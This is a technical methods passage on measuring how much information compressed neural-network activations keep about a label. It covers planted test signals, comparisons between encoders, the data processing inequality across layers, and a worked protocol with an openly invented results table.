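*On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) projects the activations of three image classifiers onto the 14 to 16 components that hold 95% of the variance, and accuracy changes by at most 0.06 percentage points. This tests only the classes the networks had learned to separate, although the paper concludes that most dimensions are "noise". Training tends to make differences between those classes account for a large share of the variance. Another label, such as the colour of the background, could still depend on the discarded components.

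### Planting a signal of known strength

A planted signal tests the whole procedure, including the encoder's training. One way to plant a signal in a set of activations is as follows:

1. Choose a principal component, and let s be its standard deviation.
2. Toss a fair coin for each sample. Replace the sample's value on that component with s for heads and −s for tails.
3. Create a new label that agrees with the coin 80% of the time.
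4. Train the encoder again on the altered activations, and estimate the mutual information between its codes and the new label.

The true value is exactly 0.28 bits, because the activations determine the coin and have no other link to the label. The component's variance is still s², so the signal is no easier to find than the variation it replaced. Repeating the test with smaller and smaller components shows how small a component can be before the procedure fails. The test is more useful for trained encoders than for PCA, where the answer is obvious in advance because PCA loses everything beyond the last component it keeps.

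The smallest planted signals should be at least as weak as the weaker truth directions that Poulis and colleagues measured, which account for about 1% of the variance. The resampled benchmarks of Gowri and colleagues also contain a known amount of information, but it is much easier to find.

Fine-tuning can plant a signal that the model itself produces. Krasheninnikov and colleagues did this by teaching a model different names at different stages. Probe accuracy fell to 50% when they shuffled the labels, used a model without fine-tuning, or mixed the stages from the start, so the signal came from the training order. Thirty more epochs on mixed data reduced accuracy from over 90% to about 63%. By Fano's inequality, these accuracies imply at least 0.53 and 0.05 bits of mutual information, respectively. Such models would provide test signals of different strengths, but we would know only a lower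 bound on the mutual information in each.

Success with one planted signal is little evidence that the method will work for signals of another kind. A researcher who suspects an xor-like dependence can plant two fair coin flips in separate components and set the label according to whether they match.

### Comparing encoders with different objectives

No code can share more information with Y than the full activation does. If two encoders give estimates of 0.3 and 0.8 bits with the same estimator on the same new samples, and the higher estimate is not inflated, then either the first code has lost at least 0.5 bits or its estimate is too low. It also helps to train a probe on both codes together, because a better score than with either code alone suggests that each has lost information that the other kept.

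The encoders being compared should have different objectives. PCA and an autoencoder trained on X alone both favour large variations, so they may agree because they have dropped the same signal. A better comparison includes an encoder that uses Y, as when Salfati compared principal components with CCA directions in Mistral 7B. Reporting the highest result from many encoders would exaggerate the mutual information, so choosing the encoder and making the final estimate require separate samples.

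### Estimates that rise from layer to layer

If each layer is a function of the one before, then by the data processing inequality, the true mutual information with Y cannot increase from one layer to the next. Suppose the estimate is 0.4 bits from the codes of layer 5 and 0.7 bits from the codes of layer 10. At least one estimate must be wrong. If the layer 10 estimate is not too high, layer 5 must also have at least 0.7 bits of information about Y, and its code or its estimator has missed some of that information.

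The data processing inequality holds for every function, however complex, so only estimates can violate it, as Geiger explained in 2020. For example, a layer that merely spreads the activations out can raise a binned or kernel estimate. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability Through Conductance-Based Information Plane Analysis* (2024) contradicts the inequality by concluding that mutual information really did sometimes increase in higher layers of ResNet50, an image classifier. It bases this conclusion on agreement among several kinds of estimator and suggests that complex nonlinear functions may cause the increase.

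Estimates from linear probes can also rise from one layer to the next. According to *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023), they often peak in the middle layers because the probe is too weak to extract all the information from the others. This rise is not a problem if the estimates are treated as lower bounds, and the highest bound from any later layer also applies to all the earlier ones.

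The inequality holds only for variables that form a true chain, and it is easy to choose ones that don't. In a language model, attention copies information between tokens, so the last token's vector can gain information about Y from one layer to the next. Only the vectors of all the tokens together form a chain. Skip connections also let information bypass the layers inside a block, so in networks that have them, one should compare the outputs of whole blocks.

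Compression may have removed some of the dependence even if the estimates never rise, so this check could not determine whether it did in the MNIST network of Greenewald and colleagues.

### Why no check can rule out a loss

Some dependence cannot be detected by any practical probe. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the example of an encrypted message, which has as much mutual information with its topic as the plain text because unlimited computation could decrypt it. A realistic classifier, however, can extract almost none of that information. They define usable information as what a chosen family of models can extract, and prove that it can be estimated reliably from samples if the family is simple enough. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase with processing, such as decryption. A probe may therefore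 do better on a good code than on the full activations, and its score on the code is still a valid lower bound on the mutual information of both.

Unlimited computation would not remove the problem. Suppose each possible activation has a permanent label, chosen by its own coin toss. The activation then determines the label, so their mutual information is 1 bit. If every sample instead gets a fresh coin toss, the mutual information is zero. As long as no activation occurs twice, the samples from the two cases have exactly the same distribution, so no method can distinguish them. Real networks are unlikely to contain such an extreme dependence, but only assumptions about the data can exclude it.

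### A protocol for one layer and one label

Suppose a researcher has 12,000 texts with a balanced binary label. For each text, the researcher takes the last token's activation at one layer, a vector of 4,096 numbers, and uses an autoencoder to compress it to eight.

1. Split the texts by document into 6,000 for training, 1,000 for choosing settings and 5,000 for testing. Fix any outlier removal and rescaling before looking at the test set.
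2. Train the autoencoder. Estimate the mutual information between the test codes and the label with a nearest-neighbour method adapted to discrete labels, then repeat with shuffled labels.
3. Train linear and nonlinear probes on the full activations. Choose the best on the 1,000 texts set aside for this, and compute its lower bound on the test set.
4. Do the same for the code alone and for the code with the reconstruction error.
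5. Plant signals of 0.28 bits in components of different sizes, and repeat the procedure from the autoencoder's training onwards.
6. Train a second eight-number encoder to predict the label, and estimate the mutual information again.

The table gives invented results for illustration.

| Measurement | Result in bits |
|---|---|
| Estimate from the autoencoder's codes | 0.30 |
| Same estimate with shuffled labels | 0.00 |
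| Probe bound, full activations | 0.80 |
| Probe bound, code alone | 0.29 |
| Probe bound, code and reconstruction error | 0.79 |
| Planted signal of 0.28 bits in component 5 | 0.27 |
| Planted signal of 0.28 bits in component 50 | 0.01 |
| Estimate from the second encoder's codes | 0.74 |

The first estimate of 0.30 bits is at least 0.5 bits too low for the activations, apart from sampling error, even though the shuffled result looks perfect. The probe on the code agrees with the estimate, so the autoencoder probably removed the missing information, and the planted signals suggest that it drops weaker components. The researcher should report 0.30 bits as an estimate for the autoencoder's code only, and report that the activations share at least 0.80 bits with the label, or at least 0.66 bits with 99% confidence if the probe's probabilities stay between 1% and 99%.

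If all the probes had instead given about 0.30 bits, we could conclude only that these checks found no loss. The report should then name the types of probe and the smallest component in which the procedure recovered a planted signal, so that readers can judge what the checks might have missed. In either case, the report should also give the layer, token position, code length, sample sizes, preprocessing, any added noise, and the results of every encoder tried.
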